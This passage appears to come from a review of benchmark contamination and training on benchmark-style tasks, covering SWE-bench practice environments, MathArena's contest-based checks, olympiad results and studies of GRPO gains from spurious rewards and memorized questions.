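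Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. It did better than reinforcement learning that used human-written issues and tests in the same installed projects.

### The gains at the time

| Set | Tasks | Model and training | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438, from real issues | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, fine-tuned on 491 solutions | 7.0% to 20.6% |
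| SWE-RL | Real issues and their human fixes | Llama 3.3 70B, reinforcement learning | 41.0%, choosing among 500 patches per issue |
| R2E-Gym | 8,135, from commits (4,578 used) | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, fine-tuned on 3,321 solutions | 7.0% to 34.4% |
| SWE-smith | 50,137, mostly inserted bugs | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, fine-tuned on 5,016 solutions | 6.8% to 40.2% |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Bugs the model inserts itself | Code World Model 32B, reinforcement learning | Up 10.4 points |

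These figures are now out of date. By October 2026 an open model could solve 60% of SWE-Bench Pro before any of the extra training described below. The figures are also hard to compare with one another. SWE-RL scored 41.0% by generating 500 patches per issue and picking one, but 33.6% with 20 patches. Yang, Lieret and colleagues trained on more solutions, from a newer teacher model, than Pan and colleagues did. When they used only 500 solutions from older teachers, their model scored 28.2%, so their tasks account for only part of the lead over SWE-Gym.

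SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith are environments in which models can practice, but the results in the table came from distillation. A stronger model, usually one of Anthropic's Claude models, attempted the tasks, and the student model was trained on the attempts that passed the tests. Pan and colleagues, who built SWE-Gym, also added the student's own successful attempts to its training data, and its score on SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the benchmark, fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. They suggested that a better training algorithm or a stronger base model might fix this.

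### Reinforcement learning at larger scale

Later developers used such tasks for reinforcement learning with hidden tests. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a general-purpose model trained this way. Each attempt could take up to 200 turns, and training used a library of more than 20,000 installed projects in formats including those of R2E-Gym and SWE-smith.

An all-or-nothing reward gives little information on hard tasks, because the model learns nothing when every attempt in a group fails. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench itself. It attributes the project's failure to the benchmark, partly because the tasks were so hard. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by having another model score the intermediate steps of an attempt.

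Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, gave partial credit instead. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 new tasks written by experts. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 hidden checks scores 0.25, but one that breaks any test of existing behavior scores zero. Before training, the model's median failed attempt on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark that asks for new features, passed 86% of the relevant tests. In one case the model wrote nearly all of a feature but put two functions in the wrong place, and failed 16 of 137 tests.

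After training, the score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 60.1% to 64.8%, and on DeepSWE from 31.0% to 43.4%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, it rose from 67.4% to 82.0%.

Beam, an open model from Reflection, probably had the largest recent training run with a published report. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks including software, mathematics and web search, over four weeks on 10,500 chips. Some of the software tasks came from SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and a successor to SWE-rebench, a collection described below. Scores rose throughout training without reaching a plateau.

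### What excluding the test projects achieves

SWE-bench's test tasks come from 12 projects, and most builders of training sets leave those projects out. Pan and colleagues chose 11 other projects. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues excluded pull requests from the 12, and Yang, Lieret and colleagues removed the 12 from their list of candidate projects. Jain, Singh and colleagues discarded 3,557 of their 8,135 tasks (44%) because they came from those projects.

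Excluding whole repositories is a simple and strict form of decontamination. Leaving out every Django task, for example, also removes reworded Django issues, which a filter that compares words can miss. It also stops a model from becoming familiar with the code it will be tested on.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues measured how much that familiarity helps. They took a version of SymPy from just before January 2022, inserted bugs into it, and fine-tuned models on 700 solutions. Then they tested the models on 22 newer SymPy tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their 32-billion-parameter model improved from 33.3% to 42.4%, and a smaller one scored 21.2%, compared with 13.6% when trained on 700 solutions from 100 projects. Each gain is about two tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the results suggest that a developer could raise a SWE-bench score by training on the benchmark's 12 projects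 without copying any test tasks.

Excluding projects at this stage can't undo what a model learned earlier. The base models had already been trained on large amounts of public code, and researchers later found signs that some models had memorized SWE-bench tasks.

The practice tasks also still closely resemble SWE-bench. In all the main sets except SWE-RL and self-play, they are Python tasks with a written issue and hidden tests. The model often uses the same harness, the program that gives it its tools and instructions. Part of what it learns is how to work in this setting. For example, the 32-billion-parameter model got stuck repeating the same action on 29% of SWE-bench Verified tasks before training on SWE-Gym, and on 24% afterwards.

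However, close resemblance to SWE-bench may matter less than expected. Yang, Lieret and colleagues compared their ways of making bugs, and expected undone pull requests to work best because they are the most like SWE-bench. A small model scored 9.2% when trained on solutions to those tasks, 8.8% with bugs from rewritten functions, and 8.6% with bugs inserted by a program. These differences are well within the margin of error.

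### SWE-rebench, a source of both practice and test tasks

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated the whole process, including installation. A language model reads a project's documentation, writes installation instructions, and revises them if they fail. This produced a working installation for at least one task in 31% of the projects. The pipeline started with about 450,000 pull requests and produced 21,336 Python tasks from 3,468 projects.

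Because the pipeline keeps finding new issues, it can supply test tasks as well. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues selected 294 recent tasks for a benchmark, ran every model five times with the same harness, and marked results where an issue was older than the model. This is the approach that LiveCodeBench had taken with programming contests. They then compared scores on SWE-bench Verified with scores on tasks from March and April 2025:

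| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |

Contamination could explain some of these drops, but the new tasks may also be harder. People had checked the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while a fine-tuned model rated the new ones. Its ratings of whether an issue was clear were correct 79% of the time, slightly less often than if it had given every issue the more common rating (80%). Some of the new tasks may therefore be impossible to solve from the issue alone.

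Comparing the two DeepSeek versions avoids part of this problem, since both were tested on the same tasks. The later version scored 4.5 points higher on SWE-benchVerified but no higher on the new tasks from March and April. It did score 2.6 points higher on tasks from January, so the comparison is only weak evidence that its progress was specific to the older benchmark.

The public dataset includes the 294 test tasks, so a developer who trains on all of it also trains on the test. The dates protect the benchmark only for models trained before the issues appeared, and later models need newer tasks. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) extended the pipeline to 20 programming languages, with 32,079 fully installed tasks and more than 120,000 others based on pull requests. The pipeline runs each candidate task three times and drops it if the test results change, because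 a test that passes at random would give random rewards. Three language models must also rate the issue as clear enough, using instructions adapted from those OpenAI gave its human screeners for SWE-bench Verified.

### Exam practice or a narrower test

Practicing on SWE-bench-style tasks is not cheating if the test tasks are new, just as practicing on past exam papers is not. It is also easier to defend than most exam preparation, because programmers fix reported bugs every day and have to do it without breaking anything else. If a model gets better at fixing bugs this way by practicing on other projects, its higher score reflects a useful skill.

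Evidence also suggests that the skill carries over to other kinds of task. Self-play SWE-RL trained a model without any written issues, yet the model improved on benchmarks made of them. Mehta and colleagues checked that none of their training tasks overlapped with their six benchmarks, four of which were released after they had collected the tasks. Their model improved on all six, including two that used an unfamiliar harness. Its smallest gain was on SWE-Bench Pro, whose format was among the closest to that of the training tasks.

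If the model had mainly learned the format, it would probably have shown the opposite pattern, although it also had less room to improve on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it gained much more. The researchers work for Surge AI, which made the training tasks, and they ran each benchmark only once.

The argument against such training is that practice makes models harder to compare, as it does with contest problems. A model that has worked through 50,000 similar tasks may outscore one that is just as good at designing software or working from a vague request. Hidden tests don't reward those abilities or readable code. Mehta and colleagues themselves note that the usual evidence for such training is a higher score on a benchmark with the same format as the training data.

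Some apparent transfer is also better formatting. After SWE-RL training, which used only software issues, the Llama model's score on the MATH benchmark rose from 63.2% to 73.7%. But when Wei, Duchenne and colleagues also accepted answers in another common format, the original model scored 70.9%, which reduced the gain from 10.5 points to 2.8.

Both sides have a point, because they use the score for different purposes. Someone who wants a model to fix bugs in well-tested Python projects has little reason to care how it learned to do so. But to judge general programming ability from the score, a reader needs to know how much the model was trained on similar tasks, and should also look at its results on other kinds of task and with other harnesses.

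## 2025 to 2026: new competitions as a check on old scores

Mathematics contests set new problems every year, so researchers can check a model's score on an old contest by testing it on the next one. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) describe a public project that does this routinely. They tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions held in 2025. Many models had done better on AIME 2024 than their AIME 2025 results would predict, although the best models also did very well on the new problems.

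### How MathArena works

MathArena follows the same steps for each contest:

1. Copy the problems when the organizers publish them, and check the copies for errors.
2. Run the models within hours of the contest, or a few days at most, with the settings their developers recommend. Each model makes four attempts at every problem.
3. Grade the attempts. For short answers, a program compares each one with the key, a language model checks it too, and a person looks at any disagreement. For proofs, two human experts mark each solution without knowing which model wrote it.
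4. Publish the average over the four attempts, along with the full text of every solution. Put a warning next to any model that came out after the contest.

A developer could in theory train a closed model on the new problems before MathArena tests it, but Balunovic and colleagues think this is very unlikely because training takes much longer than a few days. A warning means only that, given the dates, the model could have seen the problems. For example, GPT-5 scored 95% on AIME 2025 but came out six months after the exam.

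Balunovic and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of ±3.9 points for GPT-5 from 120 answers, four attempts at each of 30 questions. Their calculation treats the answers as independent, but attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so the interval is too narrow for estimating how GPT-5 would do on another year's questions.

### Allowing for a harder year

A model may score lower on AIME 2025 just because that year's exam was harder. Balunovic and colleagues correct for this using human contestants' scores, assuming that students at the same rank are about equally good each year.

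Suppose that scoring higher than 95% of students took 11 of 15 correct answers (73%) in 2024 and 10 (67%) in 2025. A model that scores 67% on the 2025 exam should then score about 73% on the 2024 exam. If it scores 87% on the 2024 exam, that score is about 13 points too high. Repeating this for every rank gives a line that shows the expected 2024 score for each 2025 score.

Many models were above the line for AIME, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, was about 40 points above it. The gaps were much smaller for HMMT, a contest run by students at Harvard and MIT, probably because fewer developers collect its problems for training.

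The correction assumes that a harder year for students is equally harder for models. This may not be true. The models in the study averaged 49% on combinatorics and 69% on number theory, so a year with more combinatorics might lower their scores more than students' scores. All the models also faced the same 60 questions, so if AIME 2025 happened to be unusually hard for models, all their scores would fall together, and a gap of 10 points is only three questions.

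However, an unlucky choice of questions can't easily explain QwQ-Preview's result, because other models took the same exams and had much smaller gaps. The HMMT results also make it less likely that models just did worse on 2025 competitions in general. Contamination of AIME 2024 is therefore the best explanation for at least part of the gap. Balunovic and colleagues count choosing models or settings by their test scores as a form of contamination. Many developers used AIME 2024 as a validation set for this purpose, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that from the effect of training on the questions.

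### New questions that were already online

A new contest may also contain old problems. Balunovic and colleagues used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 questions. They list similar problems for 8 of the 30 AIME questions and one HMMT question, including two matches that a reader reported.

The first AIME question asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Someone had already asked on Quora, a question-and-answer site, in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7. The solution is short:

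$$9b+7=9(b+7)-56$$

so b + 7 must divide 56. This leaves b = 21 and b = 49, and the answer is 70. A model that had learned the Quora solution would only have to add the two numbers.

Other matches are looser. Question 17 is to find the positive integers n for which n + 2 divides $3(n+3)(n^2+9)$, and the search found an older divisibility question about $n^2+27$. The same method works for both, but it leads to the divisors of 39 in the AIME question and of 36 in the older one. Because the answers differ, training on the older question is closer to practice on a similar problem than to a leak.

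Balunovic and colleagues say that the matches are mostly easier problems and don't affect the overall results. This seems right for strong models, which would probably solve the eight questions anyway. AIME questions get harder through each exam, and none of the eight is among the last five of either exam. But a small model that solves only six of the 30 questions could have solved several of those because it had seen the older versions. Rescoring the models without the eight questions would show how much the matches affect the results.

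### Small models trained by reinforcement learning

In April 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues used AIME 2025 to check a different claim, that reinforcement learning had greatly improved small models. They took models that other teams had released and tested them all with the same software and computers, with ten runs for each AIME exam. The table shows how far some of these models scored above their starting models:

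| Model | Starting model | Gain on AIME 2024, in points | Gain on AIME 2025, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 1.5B student of R1 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| II-Thought | 1.5B student of R1 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | 1.5B student of R1 | +7.6 | +4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5B student of R1 | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | +16.4 | +15.7 |

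Scores typically varied by about 5 points between runs, so with ten runs per model the standard error of each gain is about 2 points. Most of the models built on R1's small student model showed little or no significant improvement, and Hochlehnert and colleagues considered only DeepScaleR's gains robust across the tests. The Open-RS team had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on several tests. Differences in testing can produce gains that large. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on a different computing cluster moved them by up to 8.

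Hochlehnert and colleagues see the lower scores of models trained with reinforcement learning on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024 as a sign of overfitting, but models without that training dropped too. The small model distilled from R1 fell from 28.7% to 22.3%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 20.7% to 8.7%. The drop alone is weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning, and comparing the gains from training on each exam is a better test.

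The gains of LIMR and Oat-Zero, both built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, disappeared on AIME 2025. Exposure to some of the AIME 2024 questions in pre-training is a more likely cause than a low starting score. The starting model can complete several of those questions word for word, and Open Reasoner Zero gained almost 16 points on AIME 2025 after starting from 0%.

DeepScaleR's training helped on questions from after the starting model's release in all three comparisons, but the results differ on whether it helped more on the older exam. In the table, the model gained about as much on the new exam as on the old one. In another comparison in the same paper, it gained 9.0 points on AIME 2024 and 4.4 on AIME 2025. He and colleagues also found a larger gain on the older exam.

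Gains from fine-tuning on the written solutions of stronger models carried over better to the new exam. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, scored 18.2 points above Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME 2024 and 18.7 points above it on AIME 2025. Its successor, OpenThinker2, scored much higher than OpenThinker on both exams but lower on MATH-500, with 81.6% compared to 88.3%. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that OpenThinker2's developers chose their training data to suit the tests they planned to report.

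These results show that a gain on AIME 2024 alone was poor evidence that a training method worked. They cover small models from the first months after R1, most of them trained on modest budgets. They don't show that reinforcement learning fails in general, and Open Reasoner Zero is a counterexample in the same table.

### High scores on contests that models could not have seen

The same checks show that memorized contest questions can't explain most of the progress in 2025. OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31, 2025, a few days before the first AIME exam of that year. In MathArena's tests, it scored 86.7% on AIME 2025 and 67.5% on that February's HMMT, while the top 1% of human contestants scored 84.4% and 66.8%. DeepSeek-R1, which also came out before both contests, scored 70.0% on AIME 2025, compared with the 79.8% DeepSeek reported for AIME 2024. Even if contamination caused the whole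 difference, R1 still solved 21 of the 30 new questions on average. GPT-4o, a model without long reasoning, solved between three and four.

Models also ranked in similar orders on different contests. Balunovic and colleagues measured this with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.8 among AIME, HMMT and CMIMC, a contest run by students at Carnegie Mellon. If a model had done well on AIME mainly by recalling old questions, it should have ranked lower on the less familiar contests.

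This agreement supports the rankings more than the scores. If contamination raised every model's AIME score by 10 points, the order would stay the same. The models also ranged from 3% to 95% on AIME, and almost any mathematics test would put models that far apart in roughly the same order. Near the top, the order could change a lot between competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.5% on AIME and 58.1% on CMIMC, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano scored 85.0% and 73.8%.

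Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, sorted the 2025 problems by difficulty, again using only that year's contests to limit contamination. Several models solved more than 95% of the first 13 questions on each AIME exam. GPT-5 scored 69% on the last two questions of each exam. It solved every one of them at least once in four attempts, but not reliably.

Epoch AI also found that published solutions don't guarantee success. It gave Google's public Deep Think model two problems from the 2024 olympiad, and the model failed both in all ten attempts, although the solutions had been online for about a year.

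### AIME reaches its ceiling

Balunovic and colleagues expected models to exhaust short-answer contests "possibly as early as 2026", and they were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 98.13% on the 60 questions from 2024 and 2025, according to *AIME*, a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI. The model attempted each question eight times and got about nine of the 480 answers wrong. Twelve models scored above 95%, and by April 2026 the company had stopped running the test on new models.

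All twelve models came out after both exams, so their scores could include some recall. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), which describes MathArena's later work, reports similar results on newer questions. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT. It came out in April, two months after the exams, so it too could have seen the questions. But earlier models had done well on exams that were new to them, so a model would hardly need to have seen the questions to do well.

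Contamination is hard to detect when scores are this high. If a model solves 97% of new questions, memorizing the whole exam could add only 3 points, which is less than the uncertainty in the score. Dekoninck and colleagues have retired AIME from MathArena's active tests, though they still consider it useful for small models and for research on training methods.

Apex, a harder short-answer test, consists of 12 contest problems from 2025 that four leading models had failed in every attempt. By 2026, the best score on it was 80%.

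### Olympiad proofs

Progress on proofs came later and was faster. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), the next stage after AIME, has six problems that require full proofs. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, had human experts grade models on the 2025 exam. The best model released before the exam scored just under 5%. Some models that did very well on AIME-style questions could hardly write a proof, so their AIME scores were a poor guide to general mathematical ability, whether or not those scores were contaminated.

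For the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, MathArena gave models more help. Each model wrote 32 proofs for each problem, compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and submitted the winner. GPT-5 scored 38%, or 16 of 42 points, three short of a bronze medal. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32%. After looking at some of the raw proofs, one grader estimated that scores would have been below 10% without this selection. GPT-5 came out a few weeks after the olympiad, so Gemini's result is safer to compare with later years.

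That summer, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 points with unreleased models that were far ahead of these public ones. OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, said its model worked under the students' rules and time limits, with no tools or internet access. Both gold-medal models solved every problem except the hardest. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that this was not very surprising, because public models had already shown much of the necessary ability on the USAMO that spring.

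In March 2026, MathArena tested models on a new USAMO. Dekoninck and colleagues had three language models grade each proof, took the lowest mark once the three roughly agreed, and then reviewed every solution by hand. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, both released in February, scored 74.4% and 47.0%. GPT-5.5, released the month after the exam, scored 98.2%. Among models certainly released before the exam, the best score rose from under 5% to 74% in a year.

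The human review mattered because a single model can grade too leniently. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave its own proofs 85.7% and Claude's 66.1%, while the reviewed scores were 74.4% and 47.0%. A developer who relied on Gemini's grades alone would have overstated the results by more than contamination usually does.

The organizers of the Putnam undergraduate contest gave MathArena the problems at the time of the December 2025 exam and had their own jury grade the AI solutions. A DeepSeek model, using the proof-checking procedure from DeepSeekMath-V2, scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants. Shao and colleagues' earlier score of 98% was on the 2024 Putnam, whose problems were already public. The two scores come from different models and graders, so the 12-point difference doesn't measure contamination. But the new result shows that most of the earlier performance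 did not depend on having seen the problems.

Two Chinese companies reported perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, RedNote with dots-note-3.0 and Huawei with Celia. Seven of the 666 students got full marks. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit solutions by a deadline. RedNote says that the rules forbade human help and that the olympiad's organizers graded the solutions. According to Chen, dots-note-3.0 is the lightest of the three models in its family.

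Other tests on the same six problems were less formal. An investor at Menlo Ventures reported on LinkedIn that four more AI systems had scored 42. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, by the coding-agent company Cline, describes a DeepSeek model that reached a gold-medal score at very low cost. In the same test, a small Qwen model scored 16 points, the same as the median student. These results are weaker evidence than the official ones, but they suggest that high scores were no longer limited to a few secret models.

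The olympiad results are the strongest evidence from contests that models can solve new problems. The problems are harder than AIME questions, a lucky guess earns little credit, and companies had no access to them before the exam. The main weakness is that there are only six problems a year, each worth a sixth of the total, so the scores are better for measuring the progress of the best models than for telling which of two models is ahead.

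### Problems that nobody had solved

In late 2026, AI systems proved several long-standing open conjectures in mathematics. These proofs are relevant to contamination because a model can't have copied a solution that nobody had written. Even a new contest problem has an official solution before the exam, and an older version of the problem may be online. Neither is likely for a conjecture that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades.

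Evaluators still need to check that the result is new. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly private problems. GPT-5.4 solved one of them after apparently finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

A new proof also doesn't validate any particular benchmark score. A model that can prove an open conjecture may still have memorized AIME 2024, in which case its score on that exam doesn't measure how well it answers new questions. One model's proof is no evidence about another model's scores. Published proofs are successes, often reached with a great deal of computation, while a benchmark score is supposed to count failures too.

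MathArena now tries to combine the two kinds of evidence by making tests from new research. Every month, for a test called ArXivMath, Dekoninck and colleagues use a language model to find recent mathematics papers and turn their main results into questions with a single answer. A person then checks the questions. Models can run programs but have no internet access, so they can't look up the paper, and MathArena retires each set after three months. Of the 57 questions in the August 2026 set, 25 came from papers that had settled an open problem.

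GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 96.5% on that set. Even if all its errors were on the 25 open-problem questions, it would have answered about 92% of those correctly. A correct final answer is weaker evidence than a full proof, but the score counts failures as well as successes. Dekoninck and colleagues also report that models nearly always do about equally well on sets from before and after the models' release, which suggests that leaks have had little effect so far.

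Dekoninck and colleagues also used the method to produce training data, generating almost 6,000 questions from older papers. They had a larger Qwen model write solutions, then fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on those solutions. The small model's score rose by 2.8 points on ArXivMath and by 10.6 points on a true-or-false version of a companion test of whether models recognize false mathematical claims.

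## Mid-2025 to early 2026: gains from random rewards and memorized test questions

Reinforcement learning on competition problems should work only if the rewards depend on whether the answers are right. In June 2025, a group mainly at the University of Washington found a popular model for which this mattered much less than expected. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by GRPO on DeepScaleR's problems, with 16 attempts at each, and changed only the rule for giving rewards. A coin flip produced about three-quarters of the gain that the answer key did:

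| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the model's most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Matching a majority answer that was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards raised the model's score from 49.4% to about 71%. Researchers call a reward "spurious" if it carries no correct information about whether an answer is right.

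The wrong-answer reward still carries some signal. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong answers are close to the right ones, so the reward still favors mostly sound reasoning, and that the model has to write a readable answer to earn it. A reward assigned by coin flip has neither advantage, so its result is the hardest to explain.

Among the other models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved only with informative rewards, such as correct answers or majority votes, and OLMo 2 7B improved only with correct answers. The gains also depended on the age of the test. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points from rewards for correct answers and 10.2 from random ones. On the newer AIME 2025, rewards for correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

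These results cast doubt on other research, because many teams were testing new training methods only on Qwen models. Shao and colleagues reran two such methods, one that rewards majority answers and one that trains on a single problem. Both worked well on Qwen models but often did not improve other models.

### Why random rewards should average to nothing

GRPO makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. Suppose a model makes two attempts at a problem, one right and one wrong, and a separate coin flip decides each reward. There are four equally likely outcomes:

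1. Both attempts get a 1. Both rewards equal the average, so the model doesn't change.
2. Both get a 0, and again the model doesn't change.
3. Only the right attempt gets a 1. The advantages are +1 for the right attempt and −1 for the wrong one, so the right one becomes more likely.
4. Only the wrong attempt gets a 1. The advantages are reversed, and the wrong attempt becomes more likely.

The last two outcomes cancel out on average. The same is true for groups of any size, because the reward is independent of what the model wrote:

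$$\mathbb{E}[A_i\nabla_\theta\rho_i]=\mathbb{E}[A_i]\cdot\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\rho_i]=0$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of attempt i, and $\nabla_\theta\rho_i$ is the change in the parameters that would make that attempt more likely.

Random rewards don't favor correct answers, even when most of the model's attempts are correct. If 12 of 16 attempts are right, coin flips will reward about six of them and penalize the rest.

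A single update is rarely zero, so the model's score should rise and fall, but the average over many runs should stay flat. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards under several algorithms. The score stayed flat with two algorithms that closely follow the unbiased update. With GRPO, it rose in one run and fell in another that differed only in its random choices. In a toy problem with two equally good options, GRPO also drifted towards whichever option had been more likely at the start, so something in GRPO biases its updates.

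### How clipping can favor likely words

Shao and colleagues proposed that the cause is clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one batch can change the model. In their setup it works like this:

1. The model writes 1,024 attempts (16 at each of 64 problems) and then goes through eight updates, each using 128 of the attempts.
2. At the first update, the model is identical to the one that wrote the attempts, so the ratio $\rho$ of new to old probability is 1 for every word and clipping does nothing. After that, the ratios start to spread out.
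3. Suppose a word's ratio has drifted above 1.2. If the word belongs to a rewarded attempt, clipping removes the upward push. If it belongs to a penalized attempt, the downward push remains. The average push is now downward.
4. If the ratio has drifted below 0.8, the reverse happens and the average push is upward.

In symbols, the average push on a word is

$$\begin{cases}+\mu\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if }\rho<0.8\\ 0 & \text{if }0.8\le\rho\le1.2\\ -\mu\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if }\rho>1.2\end{cases}$$

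where $\mu$ is the average advantage when negative advantages count as zero.

Clipping affects likely and unlikely words differently. A word with a probability of 0.85 would have to rise above 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02 before clipping pushed it down, which is impossible, so clipping can only push it up. A word with a probability of 0.02 is pushed down after even a small accidental rise, as soon as it passes 0.024. Over many updates, the model should therefore rely more on what it already does most often. The average probability of the words in the model's attempts did rise during training with clipping, and it stayed about level without it.

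Shao and colleagues also disabled clipping in three ways, and random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain. But two of the methods also cut the number of updates to an eighth. The third, deleting the clipping step from the code, gave very erratic results, and some runs still reached high scores. The June 2025 version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work, while the February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

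In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of words. They calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Their model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it.

The size comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the unclipped part averages out over many updates, while even a small bias from clipping accumulates. The runs without clipping are better evidence. They show that gains can occur without clipping, though it may still contribute in other runs.

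Chen and colleagues explain the improvement by saying that strong models lose less from random rewards. Their formula can explain why strong models have steadier scores, but not why those scores rise. If 12 of 16 attempts are correct, the total push towards the correct attempts under accurate rewards is 12 × 4/16 = 3, and the average loss from random rewards is also 3. The two amounts are equal however strong the model is, so the formula predicts no average gain.

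### Reasoning in code

If GRPO strengthens a model's habits, random rewards will help only a model whose habits are good. Shao and colleagues found one such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500. To find the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote a short program for the distance formula. It then wrote 10.816653826391969 as the program's output, although it could not run code. Every digit except the last is correct. The model then gave the exact answer, $3\sqrt{13}$.

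Before training, 61% of the model's answers that contained code were correct, compared with 28% of those that didn't. The paper also gives 29% and 35% for the accuracy without code, but only 28% fits the overall score of 49.4%. Random rewards gradually raised the share of answers containing code to 96%.

To test whether code caused the improvement, Shao and colleagues made untrained models begin every answer with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. Differences in how well models use code also help explain why other models didn't benefit from random rewards. Strengthening the habit of using code would not help a fine-tuned version of OLMo 2, which already used code in 98% of its answers but got only 21% of those right, compared with 40% of its answers in words.

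Code explains only part of the gain. If the model's accuracy on answers with code and on answers without it had each stayed the same, raising the share of answers with code from 65% to 96% would have raised its score to about 60%, which accounts for 10 of the 21 points. When the researchers withheld rewards from any answer that contained Python, the format reward no longer raised the MATH-500 score, but the wrong-answer reward raised it as much as before. Another reward, for answers that didn't keep repeating the same string, also improved the Qwen-Math models. Shao and colleagues therefore present code as only one example of a useful habit.

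### Questions that the model could finish by itself

A month later, Wu and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*: Qwen2.5 had seen the test questions in pre-training, and random rewards helped it recall the answers. Their evidence came from the same completion test that revealed memorized AIME 2024 questions, in which a model sees only the first part of a question. They ran it on six benchmarks, with the model always choosing the most likely next word. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model completed word for word:

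| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 80% | Given 60% | Given 40% | Llama 3.1 8B, given 80% | Given 60% | Given 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8 | 54.6 | 39.2 | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| AMC | 55.4 | 42.2 | 36.1 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |

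The 80% columns show that completing a short ending is weak evidence of memorization. Given the first 80% of each question, both models completed a few AIME 2025 questions that they couldn't have seen, probably because many AIME questions end in stock phrases. Given only the first 60%, neither model completed any questions from the two new tests, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completed more than half of MATH-500.

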